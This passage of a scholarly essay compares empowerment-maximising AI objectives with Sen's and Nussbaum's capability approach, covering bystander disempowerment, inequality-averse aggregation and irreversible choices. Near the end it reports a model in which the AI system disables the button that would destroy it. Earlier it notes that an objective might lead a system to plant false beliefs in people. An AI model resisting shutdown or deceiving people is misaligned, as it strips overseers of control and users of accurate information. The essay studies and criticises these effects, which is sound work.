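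This calculation accounts for an obstacle that nobody could find by inspecting roads and laws. The women in Robeyns's patriarchal community, who had learned to stay indoors, face a similar obstacle. But the numbers are hard to know. If Esha has never tried to go to town, the figure of nine times in ten can come only from a model of how she would behave.

The experimental evidence for this approach is slight so far. Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version on a small grid in which a locked door separated one simulated person from her goal. The robot had no information about her goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the person's way. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves larger tests to a companion paper.

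### Who decides what counts as a different state

Every one of these measures requires someone to decide when two situations count as different states. On a grid, each square can be a separate state, but people's lives have no such obvious divisions. If a district records where people work but not what they earn, a well-paid job and a badly paid job at the same workshop are the same state, and a system that maximises empowerment is not rewarded for raising anyone's pay. If the district also records the colour of people's front doors, the system can increase empowerment by giving people paint, because each colour they could choose counts as a different state.

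Heitzig and Potham avoid a list of fundamental capabilities partly because compiling one is difficult. But whoever chooses the states and possible goals does much the same job, with less public scrutiny than Sen would want. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge part of the problem, warning that a system could end up with a convenient but inaccurate set of goals.

An engineer could instead define the states using Nussbaum's list, recording things such as whether a woman can read, is healthy, and is safe from assault. That would exclude the front doors, but some reachable states would still not be worth having. A woman who is certain to stay healthy has no empowerment with respect to her health, while a woman who can choose between health and malaria has 1 bit.

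### When one person's options cost another's

An assistant that increases one person's options can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work. The assistant can do this without detecting its effect on the team.

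Yang and colleagues study an assistant that maximises one user's effective empowerment while a bystander shares the space. They say the assistant has disempowered the bystander if her effective empowerment is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

They also prove a condition under which this must happen. Some actions help the user but make the bystander lose at least δ. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant would, with later actions counting for less, and let ε be the most the bystander could gain from everything else. She loses overall if ηδ > ε. For example, if η is 5, δ is 0.2 bits and ε is 0.6 bits, she loses at least 0.4 bits. The proof does little more than add up losses and gains, and it does not show how often an assistant would behave this way.

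Yang and colleagues generated grids with walls, movable boxes and goals. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 per cent of grids, depending on the conditions. They counted even a tiny drop in the bystander's empowerment, so these percentages do not measure how much bystanders lost. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, and the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even on the same layouts, so designers can influence the problem through the objective they choose. The simulated people followed fixed strategies, whereas a real colleague might start booking rooms earlier or complain.

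Heitzig and Potham put everyone's power into the objective. If person h has I bits of power, written I_h, the combined score is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I_h), summing over people

The parameter ξ controls how strongly the system avoids inequality. With ξ at 1, as in the 2025 version, two people with 1 bit of power each give a sum of ½ + ½, so P is 0. If one of them loses her only choice, her power falls to zero and her term in the sum rises to 1. The sum is then more than 1 and P is negative no matter how much the other person gains, so a system that maximised P would never make this trade.

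The protection is weaker when more people benefit. Three people with 1 bit each give a sum of 1.5 and a P of −0.58. If one drops to zero and the others rise to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25 and P rises to −0.32, so the system would take away that person's last choice. ξ would have to be about 10 to rule this out when 1,000 other people with 1 bit each could gain. Nussbaum's thresholds protect each person regardless of how many others would benefit, whereas this objective does so only if its designers choose ξ with the size of the population in mind.

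Combining everyone's power could also give the system a reason to deceive people. Heitzig and Potham note that it might encourage false beliefs about how others will behave if the truth would leave people less able to achieve their goals. In a district where families cut their daughters because everyone else does, it might tell parents that most families had already stopped. The lie might protect many girls, but public reasoning, as Sen describes it, depends on people having accurate information. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty to discourage this.

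Some options consist of harming another person. If a law lets husbands rape their wives with impunity, a system that considers only the husband's empowerment will count this as an extra option for him. Heitzig and Potham's combined score includes the wife's loss of power. The score also penalizes inequality, which counts further against the law if she has less power to begin with. They expect, but have not formally proved, that their system would be even less likely to provide people with the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves.

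Still, their score treats the husband's impunity as a gain for him, as Carter's account of freedom does. The score also counts harm only when it reduces what someone can do. An assault that left a woman's later options unchanged would not lower the score, although it would violate her bodily integrity.

### Children and permanent losses

An objective that measures long-term power gives a system reasons to protect children. Genital cutting can permanently remove options a girl might otherwise have as an adult, and learning to read adds new ones. This fits Nussbaum's argument from preparation. But these objectives have no separate rule for children. They distinguish children from adults only by their circumstances, how reliably they choose and how much time they have ahead of them. The objectives also don't count what a dying nine-year-old gains from school, unless it increases what she can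 do in the time she has.

Adults often give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues observe that a family with a child has fewer choices about where to go on holiday, yet nobody wants an assistant that makes it harder for people to have children. A nun who takes a vow also limits her later options. Capability theorists can respect both decisions, whereas a system that maximises empowerment has an incentive to discourage them.

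Heitzig and Potham's objective avoids part of this problem. If a system always refused to help with irreversible choices, having a child would no longer be a goal the woman could attain with its help, so her power would be lower from the start. The system therefore has a reason to do as she asks, perhaps after asking her to confirm, but it would weigh that reason against the power she would lose later. Nussbaum would not let a government obstruct a competent woman's decision about her family on the ground that she would have less power later.

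In Heitzig and Potham's 2026 model, a person can do more with an AI system's help than without it, so destroying the system would permanently reduce her power. Under most settings of the model, the system disables the button that would destroy it. It leaves a pause button working unless it predicts that she would use either button too often or lose too much without its help. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases people's combined power.

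Pettit's example of the oil-rich ruler shows the problem with an assistant that a person cannot get rid of. She depends on something she does not control, as the ruler's subjects did, even if the assistant has correctly calculated that she can do more with its help.

Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could instead give a system some other aim and forbid it to let people's long-term power fall. This rule would need an exception for options that people choose to give up, or it would prevent the system from helping a couple have a child. The exception would also have to cover a decision to destroy the system. To apply it, the system would have to distinguish a woman who has decided to give up an option from one who has stopped believing she could have it.
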